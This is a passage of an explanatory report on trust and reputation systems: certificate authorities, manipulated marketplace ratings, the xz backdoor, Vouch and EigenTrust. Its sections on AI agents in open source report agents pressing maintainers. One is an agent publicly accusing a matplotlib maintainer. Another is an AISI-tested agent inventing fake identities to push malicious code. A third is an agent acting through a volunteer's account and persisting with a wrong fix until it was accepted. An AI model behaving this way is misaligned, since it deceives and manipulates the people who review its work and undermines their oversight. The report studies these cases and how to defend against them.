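StartCom set up a new system and applied to return, but Mozilla required it to pass new audits first. In April 2017, before StartCom had passed them, the French authority Certinomis signed certificates for two of StartCom's new intermediates. This practice, called cross-signing, lets certificates from one authority form a valid chain to another authority's root. A browser that rejected StartCom's root would accept StartCom's certificates anyway, because it trusted Certinomis.

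Certinomis took 111 days to disclose the cross-signatures. Rudenberg (2017), in *StartCom cross-signs disclosed by Certinomis*, posted dozens of faulty certificates that the new intermediates had already issued, and asked what purpose Mozilla's conditions served if StartCom could avoid them this way. Kathleen Wilson, who helped run Mozilla's root programme, was less sure and replied that new authorities often rely on a cross-signature while they wait for approval, and that this is acceptable if the signer makes them follow the rules. Certinomis said it had held back the cross-signed certificates until StartCom passed an audit, so StartCom could not have used them earlier.

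Mozilla's *CA/Certinomis Issues* later judged that Certinomis had helped StartCom get around its conditions, and noted that StartCom's audit had reported unresolved problems. Certinomis's chief executive denied this. He wrote that the company had asked Mozilla in advance, broken no rule and revoked both certificates when Mozilla objected. Mozilla replied that Certinomis had proposed one plan and carried out another.

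Whatever Certinomis intended, this was reputation laundering. Certinomis's good standing would have made StartCom's certificates acceptable when StartCom could not win acceptance on its own, and ordinary users would have seen nothing unusual. It failed because disclosure let outsiders inspect the link and complain, and Mozilla then blocked both intermediates. In May 2019, after many further errors by Certinomis, Mozilla decided to remove Certinomis's root as well, and this time announced in advance that it would treat any cross-signature of the old root as a violation.

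### What browser makers changed

The timestamps that exposed WoSign came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google designed after the DigiNotar attack. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects public certificates without enough of these timestamps. The web security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that the logs therefore contain every public certificate a user is likely to encounter without a warning. Anyone can search the logs, which are designed so that an operator cannot alter or delete an entry without detection. If an intruder issued a false Google certificate today, as happened at DigiNotar, Chrome would reject it unless it had been publicly logged.

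Recording certificates in public logs makes wrongly issued ones detectable but does not prevent them, and somebody still has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that address for its domain name lookup service. Fina said it had been testing its systems. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them, and they attracted attention only in September 2025. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Chrome, Firefox and Apple did not, so the risk depended on which list a user's software followed. Cloudflare found no evidence that the certificates had been misused.

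A second remedy restricts what an intermediate may sign. The intermediate's certificate can limit it to certain domains or forbid it to appoint further intermediates. Symantec had given the bank UniCredit an intermediate without such limits, and UniCredit went on issuing non-compliant certificates without a proper audit, including one after Symantec told it to stop. Restricting the intermediate to UniCredit's own domains would have kept those errors from affecting anyone else. Domain limits are harder to apply to authorities that sell to the public, since their customers may own any domain. Mozilla considered restricting Certinomis to French government sites, but dropped the idea after objections that these sites were too important to leave with an unreliable authority.

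Shorter lifetimes limit how long a mistake can last. Google proposed in 2017 to cap new Symantec certificates at nine months, so that any future removal could be finished in that time. It dropped the cap from the revised plan, which Markham (2017) shared in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. In April 2025, however, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the industry-wide maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes make authorities check the facts again more often, but trust still doesn't decay, because a certificate remains fully valid until it expires.

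Short lifetimes and public logs have also made it easier to remove an authority. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, citing years of rule-breaking and broken promises to improve. Certificates logged before the cut-off in November would work until they expired, so website owners had time to switch. Chrome used the date in the logs, not the date the authority had written, so backdating certificates, as WoSign had done, would not work. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025. Google applied the same method to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with two months' notice before a cut-off at the end of July 2025.

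Google removed these three authorities for repeatedly failing to follow the rules and correct mistakes, although none had suffered a known break-in like DigiNotar's. It took those failures as a sign of how they would handle something worse. Browser makers thus keep a record of how authorities behave and can act on it, but they keep no such record for the websites that authorities certify.

### Certificates for AI agents

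Several identity schemes for AI agents copy this design. Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol in 2025 so that agents from different makers could work together. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, web address and skills. Later versions allow, but don't require, the publisher to sign the card. A signature lets a buyer detect changes to the card and, if the buyer has a trustworthy copy of the publisher's key, confirm who signed it.

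The Agent Name Service, which Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closer to the web's system. It is a directory in which an agent's name includes its provider, capability and version. A registration authority checks the applicant, a certificate authority issues a certificate, and a buyer's agent follows the chain to a root before making contact.

With this, Agent A, which has two dollars to spend on its invoices, could be confident that it had reached the agent it looked up and that nobody had altered the card on the way. If the work was bad, A would know which name to avoid. But the skills on the card are the provider's own claims, and the signature proves only that the provider made them.

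A valid certificate also doesn't show that the agent behind it is the one A dealt with last week. The owner can replace the underlying model or its instructions while keeping the same name and key. The version number in an Agent Name Service name reveals the change only if the owner updates it honestly. An authority will revoke a certificate if someone steals the key, but it usually has no duty to do so if the agent takes A's two dollars and returns an empty spreadsheet.

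Certificates are also weak protection against Sybil attacks and whitewashing. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free and automatically, accounts for 46.1% of those on the web, according to Unmitigated Risk. Anyone who owns a domain can create any number of names under it and get a valid certificate for each. If an agent directory has equally light checks, one owner can fill it with hundreds of properly certified agents. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but buyers would still learn nothing from them about the quality of an agent's work. For that, they would need a separate record of conduct, which registries such as ERC-8004 are meant to provide.

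Whoever builds A must also choose its root store. If A accepts any authority for any agent, it has the same weakest-link problem as a browser. A narrower rule would let each company's authority sign only for that company's agents, so a break-in at one authority could not let an attacker convincingly impersonate another company's agent.

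## Online marketplaces: bought, traded and inflated ratings

A certificate can confirm who a seller is, but a buyer also wants to know whether the goods will arrive. Online marketplaces therefore kept public records of how people had traded. The best known was on eBay, an auction site where buyers usually paid strangers first and then waited for the goods.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

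When an eBay auction ended, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. eBay subtracted the number of people who had rated a seller negatively from the number who had rated the seller positively, and showed the result on all of that seller's listings. This was a global score based on the direct trust of earlier customers. A buyer knew nothing about those customers' honesty and had to rely on eBay's rule that only people who had completed a sale together could rate each other.

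Most early studies found that sellers with better scores got higher prices. But those sellers also tended to be more experienced, so they may have written better listings and answered questions faster. To separate these effects, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. For each pair, he chose at random which lot to sell under his established name and which under a new one. He listed the two lots two weeks apart, gave each account's pages a different look, and provided the same service under every account.

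A pricing mistake spoiled two pairs, leaving 198. The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's past customers, who could judge him from experience without the score. They made up 24% of the bidding on his established account but only 11% on the new ones.

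In a smaller experiment on bad ratings, the researchers used invented buyers to purchase lots from three of the new accounts and complain about the goods. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but the researchers' best guess was that buyers looked only at the net score and didn't click through to the details. If so, they missed a useful warning. On one day in 1999, eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers who already had one such rating.

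Resnick and colleagues ran seven seller accounts and several invented buyers on eBay, apparently without any bidder noticing, and a fraudster could have done the same.

### Favours and retaliation

Resnick and colleagues cite earlier data in which eBay buyers gave sellers a negative rating only 1% of the time. Buyers held back partly out of courtesy and partly because the seller might give them a negative rating in return. That could hurt buyers who also sold on eBay, because the site added together the ratings people earned as buyers and as sellers.

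Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, combined data from eBay and other sites with laboratory experiments. They found that reciprocity between buyers and sellers distorts ratings and makes trade less efficient. But the hope of getting praise in return also prompts people to report sales that went well. One remedy is to hide each rating until both sides have submitted theirs.

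eBay chose a different remedy in 2008, when it stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. Buyers could then complain without fear of a bad rating in return, and their ratings of sellers nevertheless improved. Either bad sellers had left or the remaining ones were behaving better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, and concluded that sellers had improved their behaviour.

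Ratings can be useful even when they are biased. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and a survey. They estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could correctly predict a seller's type more than 95% of the time. That result applies to ratings from genuine customers, but sellers can also get ratings from people who never wanted the goods.

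### One-cent sales on eBay

eBay required a sale before each rating, so false praise cost money, but not much. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (University of California, Berkeley, 2007) summarises a search by Jennifer Brown and John Morgan for listings that seemed to have no purpose except to generate ratings. Between June and December 2005 they found 6,526 such listings from 526 sellers, and 5,127 of the items sold. Most had a fixed price of one cent. The seller paid 30 cents in fees on each one-cent sale, losing 29 cents, and buyer and seller could then praise each other. Brown and Morgan paid a cent for a three-page "ebook" that advised readers to buy 100 nearly free items to reach a score of 100 within days.

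One seller posted 304 of these offers, lost $87.64 in total and reached a score of 598. He then offered plots of undeveloped land in the southern United States, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. His feedback had been 100% positive until then, but he received no positive ratings for the land. This is a plain case of reputation laundering, though it does not prove fraud. The lowest opening bid was 25 times what he had spent on his score, and the score did not show that he had earned it on one-cent sales.

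Giving larger sales more weight would have left him with about three dollars' worth of reputation. But this works only if the payments are genuine, and sellers on Taobao, China's largest marketplace for small traders, arranged full-price purchases and then refunded the buyers.

### Fake purchases on Taobao

Taobao gave a seller one point for each completed sale with a good rating. Specialised websites acted as brokers between sellers who wanted points and people willing to pose as customers. A typical fake purchase went as follows:

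1. The seller deposited the price of the goods and a commission with the broker.
2. A worker searched Taobao for the product, browsed three other shops first, pretended to chat with the seller, and then paid.
3. The seller entered a parcel tracking number bought from the broker, but usually sent nothing.
4. A few days later the worker confirmed delivery and left a top rating and a favourable review.
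5. Taobao's payment service released the money to the seller, and the broker refunded the worker and paid out 80% of the commission.

For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues monitored five brokers for two months in 2014. They recorded 219,165 tasks from 11,130 sellers, involving goods worth about $3.5 million. Workers took up new tasks within five minutes on average. Commissions averaged 28 to 38 cents and a tracking number cost 40 to 70 cents, so each point cost the seller roughly 70 cents to a dollar.

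The researchers identified 4,109 of the sellers on Taobao by accepting tasks and then cancelling them. They compared the clothing shops in this group with randomly chosen clothing shops of similar age. In four weeks the median shop that used a broker gained 22 to 30 points, depending on its age, and the median comparison shop gained none. Much of this gap probably comes from the fake purchases themselves, so it doesn't show how many real customers those purchases attracted. Taobao had caught and penalised only 89 of the 4,109 sellers, or 2.2%.

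One broker also offered to take over a seller's account and add 251 points for $96, or 10,001 points for $2,080. The researchers traced twelve customers of this service. Each got the points within a day, but their scores then stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, which suggests no rush of real sales followed. Taobao reset two of the scores to zero.

Fake purchases could be even cheaper among AI agents. Taobao sellers needed outside workers because Taobao looked for suspicious accounts, addresses and browsing habits. Someone who owns both the buying and selling agents gets the price back automatically and loses only the transaction fee.

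Stricter detection can also harm honest sellers. Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence* reports that a man named Dong had an accomplice buy 1,500 items from a rival, Paper Pass, so that Taobao would suspect it of faking sales. Taobao lowered Paper Pass's search ranking and restored it after five days, when Paper Pass contested the penalty. The estimated loss was nearly 160,000 yuan ($23,000). The same trick could work in any agent registry that automatically lowers a provider's score when its praise looks suspicious.

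### Refunded reviews on Amazon and fake stars on GitHub

Amazon labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Facebook groups through which sellers obtained fake reviews with this label. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with about 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, gave it five stars and got a refund through PayPal. Sellers also paid a commission, averaging about $6, for about 15% of the products.

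Over nine months, research assistants picked roughly 1,500 products from the groups, and the researchers compared them with 2,714 competing products. The products from the groups already averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers. Once recruiting began, the products' new ratings rose by about 0.11 stars, they received nearly twice as many reviews a week, and their average sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

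The sellers were also cutting prices and advertising more, so the reviews may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions missed the usual boost but were otherwise similar to products whose sellers bought reviews at other times. Comparing the two groups showed that fake reviews increased sales.

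After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and it rose most for new products. Many customers had evidently expected something better, which weakens the argument that buying reviews helps good new products get noticed.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The products also kept their improved positions in search results. The purchase label did not help separate honest reviews from suspect ones, because it shows that the buyer paid but not whether the seller later refunded the money. The label appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of those that remained.

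GitHub users can give stars to software projects they like without buying anything, and other people often take a high count as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), a study of the whole site over several years, found that some fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. Others served as advertising, but the benefit did not last. An AI agent that chose software by its star count could install the malware.

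### Ratings that rise by themselves

Ratings can also become less informative even when nobody is buying them. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service may explain part of the rise, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in one online labour market to raters applying lower standards.

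One explanation for inflated ratings is that the harm a rating does depends on what everyone else gets. Suppose a client is slightly disappointed with a freelancer and would like to give four stars. If nearly all freelancers have five, future clients will take four as a warning. The freelancer will lose work and may complain, so the client gives five to avoid the trouble. This makes four-star ratings rarer and more damaging, which gives the next client even more reason to give five. Eventually most scores bunch at the top and no longer separate good work from excellent work.

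The labour market then introduced a new feedback system. Clients were candid while their answers stayed private, but once the answers became public, those scores began to rise too. An agent with a fixed rule, such as hiring only providers rated above 4.5 stars, would therefore become less selective over time.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

A seller with a bad record on eBay could register again and start with a clean one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed this practice, known as whitewashing, in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, anyone can cheat, drop the name and lose nothing. Newcomers must therefore accept worse treatment until they have built up a record, which they call paying their dues.

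The dues newcomers pay through lower prices deter cheating only if they add up to at least as much as a cheat can gain. As a rough estimate from the postcard experiment, if a newcomer loses $1.20 per sale, a seller who keeps $50 without sending the goods and then returns as a newcomer would have to make about 42 sales at that discount to cancel out the gain. Honest newcomers have to accept the same discount, because buyers cannot tell them from returning cheats.

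Friedman and Resnick prove that more generous rules, such as trusting every newcomer until somebody cheats, cannot sustain much more cooperation than dues do. Their proof assumes a large market in which participants meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make honest mistakes.

One alternative is to charge newcomers an entry fee, which lets buyers trust them immediately but shuts out people who expect to earn little. Another is to give each person one free pseudonym that they cannot replace. Cryptography could do this without revealing who the holder is. The personhood credentials proposed for Linux developers use much the same idea.

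Dues are also less effective if people can sell their identities. The Taobao brokers sold buyer accounts with some age and purchase history for 20 to 50 cents each. If agent identities are as easy to transfer, a cheat can avoid the dues by buying an established one.

### What operators and the law could do

The marketplaces missed much of the manipulation, but they had ways to fight it that an open network of agents lacks. Taobao could compare payments, browsing and parcel tracking, then reset a seller's score or close the shop. Amazon could delete reviews, and eBay could change the rules for every user at once. Xu and colleagues point out that even the brokers of fake purchases handled deposits through Alipay, the payment service run by Taobao's owner, so the company could have cut off their money. On an open network, an observer may see payments between agents but often cannot tell who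 owns the agents, and no operator can close an agent's accounts everywhere.

Operators do not always have a strong reason to act. He and colleagues note that a platform may profit from fake reviews in the short run if they lead to more sales or higher prices. Courts and regulators provide some outside pressure. A Chinese court convicted Dong and his accomplice of sabotaging production. According to the presiding judge, these were the country's first convictions of that kind. In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site, against a seller of weight-loss supplements on Amazon. Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020.

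A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses to write, buy or sell fake reviews, and lets the commission seek civil penalties from those that do so knowingly. The rule could apply to a company whose AI agents buy praise for it, but investigators would first have to find out which company owned the agents.

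## The xz backdoor and vouching in open-source software

Unlike the eBay and Taobao sellers who bought ratings that did not reflect real trade, the xz attacker earned a real record through more than two years of competent, unpaid work. The attacker then used that record to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

xz is a free program for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of packages that used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, at nearly 30,000. Its main developer, Lasse Collin, ran the project as a hobby. As in most open-source projects, anyone could propose a change to the code, known as a patch. A maintainer decided which patches to accept and published releases, the finished versions that other people install. Distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora then combined these releases with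 thousands of other programs and passed them on to their users.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the attack to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed that still look fine in retrospect, and Collin had accepted four by late April 2022. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) also finds nothing malicious in Tan's first contributions to xz. It identifies one suspicious change from November 2021 but cannot determine whether it was related to the backdoor.

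On 22 April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that one of Tan's patches was taking too long. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, and in June he explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that nobody paid him for the work. Kumar replied that Collin was choking the project, and Ens suggested he hand part of it to someone else. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the addresses behind these emails had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

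On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of December Tan could add code to the project directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), without anyone's approval. Tan first published a release on 18 March 2023 and took control of the project's web page in January 2024.

### Five weeks in early 2024

Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on many Linux machines without logging in. Debian added the new version to its development branch two days later. Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get it into the next Fedora release. On 9 March, Tan published a revised version, 5.6.1, and asked Ubuntu on 28 March to adopt it. A "Hans Jansen", who seems not to exist outside this episode, also urged Debian to upgrade,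 and emails from more unknown addresses supported the request. Meanwhile Collin, apparently in good faith, proposed listing Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins on Debian's development version were using too much processor time. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) adds that they were also taking longer than usual. On 29 March, Freund told a public security list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he had first suspected Debian's own package, but the source was xz itself. Debian had withdrawn the xz release the day before, after he warned it privately. Fedora's development version and the test version of Fedora 40 had also included that release.

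Someone might have broken into Tan's computer, but Freund thought this less likely because Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor caused on several mailing lists. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) confirmed that Tan had created and signed both bad releases.

### Reputation laundering by patience

Any score based on past behaviour would have rated Tan highly. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Tan in several projects. One simple score, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good after s good outcomes in n attempts:

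(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If Tan had 500 harmless patches and none yet found to be harmful, Tan's score would be 501/502, or 0.998. An honest volunteer with 20 good patches would get 21/22, or 0.95.

The formula assumes that the next outcome arises in the same way as the earlier ones. But the attacker gained little from a harmless patch except a better record, and stood to gain far more from a release that Debian and Fedora would install. Collin had also checked the early patches before accepting them, so they showed how Tan worked under supervision. Trust earned in a supervised role made Tan look safe in an unsupervised one, which is reputation laundering between roles in a single project.

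*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) lists how Tan gained standing: steady contributions, help with code review, calls for more maintainers, a move to GitHub and a growing share of the community work. Keen, honest contributors do the same things, so even a close observer would have had trouble spotting the deception. The study concludes that telling attackers from honest contributors remains a significant challenge.

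The distributions then inherited Collin's trust in Tan. A Debian user relied on Debian, Debian relied on the xz project, and Collin had let Tan act for the project. Most of those users had probably never heard of Tan. Checking the release's signature would not have protected them, because the signature was genuine. Collin could also have truthfully said that he had worked with Tan, which is half of what kernel.org asks people to state when they sign a developer's key.

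### Which kinds of decay would have helped

A score that decays only with inactivity would not have fallen, because Tan kept working until the attack. Giving less weight to old evidence would have made little difference, since the recent evidence also looked good. Reducing trust with each step along the chain would have lowered a Debian user's trust in Tan, but also their trust in an honest maintainer by just as much.

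A rule that cut trust whenever somebody gained a new power would have come closer to stopping the backdoor. It would have put Tan back on probation in March 2023, the month of Tan's first release. But the backdoored release came eleven months later, so the probation would have had to last almost a year, and an attacker who knew its length could have waited longer.

Matching the amount of review to the power a person holds would have had a better chance of stopping the attack, because it doesn't depend on predicting when a trusted person will turn malicious. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests that an xz release should have needed approval from two of three parties, such as the maintainer, someone from a distribution and a community auditor. Tan would then have had to steal a second key or get the backdoor past another inspector. The paper tested the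 approval mechanism in simulated games but did not reconstruct the xz attack, so its argument about xz rests on reasoning alone.

A second approver also has to review changes carefully. Four days after releasing the backdoor, Tan disabled one of xz's security features with a tiny typing error, and the project's records list Collin as the committer of that change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error. An attacker who invents colleagues might also get one of them appointed as the second approver.

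rra (2024), in *A few relevant quotes*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, argues that vetting should mean inspecting the work, whoever sent it. A reviewer would ask where an unusual file came from and how the contributor made it, and then try to reproduce it. This would have tested the attack itself, but it is tedious work, and Collin was already short of time.

Limits on Tan's access did help after the backdoor was discovered. Collin had kept sole control of the project's main website and his own copy of the code, so he could move xz back there after GitHub suspended his and Tan's accounts.

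### AI agents with contribution records

Tan's method took years of human effort. An AI agent can contribute to many projects at once, so an attacker could build a track record in each and use whichever gives them the most power. Ordinary users already get agents' work accepted. GitHub interviewed the maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running personal AI agents, who had merged changes from people with no background in software development. An agent wrote each change, and the contributor finished it with a maintainer's help. The volume of contributions threatened to overwhelm human review.

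In early 2026 an agent using the name Kai Gritun contributed code to well-known projects. The security company Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning activity designed to make an account look trustworthy. Human reviewers had accepted the changes, which were harmless, and Socket acknowledged that they improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so the aim may have been to attract customers. Socket showed that an agent could build a record of accepted contributions, but not that anyone planned to misuse it.

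In a second case, the agent relied on someone else's track record. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who tests software for Fedora, wrote on Fedora's mailing list that an AI agent seemed to be acting through the account of a volunteer, Nathan Giovannini. It had assigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others with dubious explanations. It had also submitted a wrong fix for Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora, and kept justifying it when people objected, until a maintainer gave in and accepted it. The Context (2026) reports that the agent's changes went out in an Anaconda release on 26 May and that the project removed them on 2 June.

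LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces Giovannini's activity in Fedora's bug tracker back to at least 2016. Williamson found nothing suspicious before 7 April 2026. The account had been quiet since January, but even a rule that halved trust for every idle year would have cut its score by only about 16% over those three months. Somebody writing as Giovannini blamed stolen credentials. Williamson could not tell whether that was true, whether Giovannini had been running the agent all along, or whether an attacker was still writing his emails. Williamson found nothing "outright *malicious*" in the agent's actions.

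A member of the Anaconda team replied that the early stage of an xz-style attack could look very similar, though he did not say this was one. He also recalled that the agent, which had sent its fix from a separate GitHub account, at first seemed to be "a new eager contributor". The ten-year record may therefore have mattered less than the agent's ability to keep giving plausible answers.

Agents can also put pressure on maintainers, as Kumar and Ens did. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, of prejudice after he rejected its patch. In a more serious case, which came to light on 28 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute's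 statement that the agent created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving the code, and that the maintainer refused. AISI had switched off safeguards that normally apply to public models, but the agent invented its fake supporters itself, apparently within a single test run, whereas the xz campaign had taken two months.

### Vouch: lists of trusted contributors

Maintainers have responded by restricting who may contribute. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Terraform, released a new tool for this called Vouch. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, describes it as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated contributions. Hashimoto argues in the project's own account, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), that the effort of understanding a project well enough to change it used to keep out most unqualified people. He says AI removed that filter,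 so he wants trusted people to vouch for newcomers explicitly.

Each project keeps a text file of usernames, each marked as vouched for or denounced. Anyone not in the file is unknown. By default, only collaborators with certain permissions can add names, so being vouched for does not let a contributor vouch for others. When somebody proposes a change, Vouch looks up the username and can automatically reject anyone who is unknown or denounced. Each project decides what earns a vouch. Hashimoto's terminal program, Ghostty, uses the system, which he still calls experimental.

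A project can also import other projects' lists, which makes trust transitive. If project P imports project Q's list and Q has vouched for Ana, P will accept her contributions even if nobody at P knows her. Her vouch counts as much at P as at Q, and P needn't know whether she earned it with a year of work or one corrected spelling mistake. GnuPG asks its users to rate each signer separately, but P accepts all of Q's judgements with a single setting. An attacker who fools one person at Q can therefore contribute to every project that imports Q's list.

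Imported lists also ignore the scope of trust. *Six degrees of separation* (neilbrown, 2025) raised this objection to webs of trust in general a few months before Vouch appeared. Denunciations can spread the same way as vouches. If Q denounces Ana over a personal quarrel, a project that imports Q's list may turn her away too, and she may never learn why. A project that requires a vouch may also reject work from unknown newcomers without reading it, even though that work could have earned them a vouch.

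The denounced list is also easy to evade if a project accepts unknown people and blocks only denounced ones, because a denounced person can return under a new username. Requiring a vouch prevents this but burdens newcomers, much as Friedman and Resnick's dues do.

Vouch would not have stopped the xz attack. Tan had four patches accepted within six months and could easily have earned a vouch. Vouch also automatically lets through collaborators with permission to change the code, so it would not have checked Tan at all from December 2022. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that such restrictions, including a new GitHub setting that lets projects accept proposed changes only from collaborators, reduce the number of bad contributions. But it adds that the xz releases came from an account that was already trusted, and that projects still lack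 reviewers and careful control of permissions. A vouch, however, only lets someone submit work, which a maintainer can still reject.

Soon after Vouch came out, rosslazer, in *Show HN*, announced an index that combines every public Vouch file on GitHub into a single weighted score for each person. Vouches from projects with more stars count for more. The planned next step was to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically, which would turn many local lists into one global score. Anyone can start a project, vouch for their own accounts there, and buy GitHub stars to give those vouches more weight.

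## EigenTrust: one trust score computed from everyone's ratings

The combined index of Vouch files weights each vouch by the project's GitHub stars. EigenTrust instead weights each participant's ratings by that participant's own trust score, which depends on the other participants' ratings, weighted the same way. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) introduced the algorithm in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, and many later designs build on it.

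Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, in which users' computers, called peers, downloaded files directly from one another. Some peers answered almost every search with decoys, files that didn't work or didn't match their names. Blocking decoys one by one was hopeless because a peer could make any number of them, so the researchers tried to identify the peers that supplied them.

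### From ratings to scores

The calculation begins with direct trust. Each time peer i downloads a file from peer j, it records +1 if the file is good and −1 if it is bad. The total is i's local score for j:

s_ij = good downloads − bad downloads

Each peer then converts its local scores into shares that add up to one, counting any negative score as zero:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum of max(s_ik, 0) over all peers k)

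If peer i's local scores for three peers are 6, 2 and −5, their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This step, called normalisation, leaves every peer with one unit of trust to give out, however many ratings it submits. Otherwise, a dishonest peer could award its friends a million points each.

Normalisation also discards information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A peer that has cheated i five times gets the same score of zero as a peer i has never met. The shares are also relative, so two peers with equal shares may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2012) point out in *EigenTrust++* that the local score itself is also flawed, because 20 good downloads and no bad ones give the same score of 20 as 10,000 good downloads and 9,980 bad ones.

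The next step derives transitive trust. To judge a stranger k, peer i asks every peer j it has dealt with for its opinion of k, and weights each answer by its own trust in j:

t_ik = sum of c_ij × c_jk over all peers j

This is the multiplication rule for a two-step chain, summed over every possible intermediary. Peer i can then ask its friends' friends, their friends, and so on. If the trust graph is well enough connected, every peer that continues long enough arrives at the same list of global scores, whatever its own experience was.

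The shares form a table, or matrix, called C, with one row for each rater. Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and t is the list of everyone's scores. Each round of asking replaces t with Cᵀt. The scores have settled when another multiplication leaves them unchanged. The settled list is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives EigenTrust its name.

A group of peers that rate only one another can defeat this simple version, because trust flows into the group and never leaves. The full algorithm therefore sends some trust back to a fixed starting point in every round:

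t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p is a list that divides one unit of trust equally among a few pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero. These peers are the trust roots, and Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the network's designers or earliest users. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of all trust that returns to them in each round. The calculation starts with t = p and repeats until the scores barely change, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. If a peer trusts nobody, the algorithm passes all of that peer's trust to the pre-trusted peers.

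The formula also describes an imaginary inspector walking through the network. At each step, the inspector returns to a randomly chosen pre-trusted peer with probability a. Otherwise, the inspector moves from the current peer i to peer j with probability c_ij. A peer's score is the fraction of time the inspector spends there in the long run.

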